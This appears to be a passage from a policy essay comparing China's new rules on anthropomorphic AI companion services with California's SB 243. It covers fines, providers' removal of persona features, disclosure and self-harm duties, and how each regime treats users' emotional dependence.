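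Chinese commentators recognise that much of this work remains. In an interview, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), the Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan argues that the principles must become "executable and auditable technical code". Xin also asks how far providers should intervene in users' lives, a fair concern given that Article 18 obliges them to look for signs of dependence in private conversations. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute says that regulators still need to refine their supervision and promote supporting standards.

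The fines are small for a large company. Where no other law sets a penalty, serious breaches can bring fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health suffers. By comparison, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million over Replika in 2025, though for breaking data protection law, not for affecting users' relationships. Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is probably the more serious threat.

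Some companies complied by removing features. Quartz (2026) reports that ByteDance planned to stop letting users customise the persona of its chatbot, Doubao, when the rules took effect, and that Alibaba had issued a similar notice for Qwen. Inspectors can easily confirm that a feature is gone, but users who had become attached to their customised personas would lose them. A rule meant to protect people from emotional dependence can therefore cause some of the distress that Replika users described.

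### What California's SB 243 requires

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, names fewer harms. Mondaq summarises the duties of companies that operate companion chatbots:

- They must give users a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is artificial and not human.
- They must have a protocol for preventing content about self-harm, and publish it on their website.
- When they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind the user to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.
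- They must warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors.
- From 1 July 2027, they must report each year to a state office on how they prevent self-harm.

An operator can show that it meets most of these duties with screenshots, a web page and a file of reports. None of the duties in this summary concerns emotional dependence in adults or the loss of other relationships, so the operator doesn't have to measure either. According to 董 and 汪, the law also excludes bots built for particular functions, video-game characters that discuss only the game, and voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship.

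辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares these laws using the Chinese draft and sees two different ideas of the user behind them. American states let individuals decide how far to take artificial intimacy and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. China treats users as vulnerable and their existing relationships as something the law should protect. The Californian approach leaves adults freer and gives officials less reason to inspect their conversations. It also relies heavily on disclosure, but many Replika users knew they were talking to software and still grieved for it.

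An operator in California could offer design A to adults and meet these duties with a notice, a suitability warning, a published protocol and, from July 2027, an annual report on self-harm. It could do this even though A's users spend three hours a week less with other people than they would with B. In China, the same operator would have to worry about what an inspector might find in its launch documents, especially if they showed that it chose A over B because users found A hard to leave.
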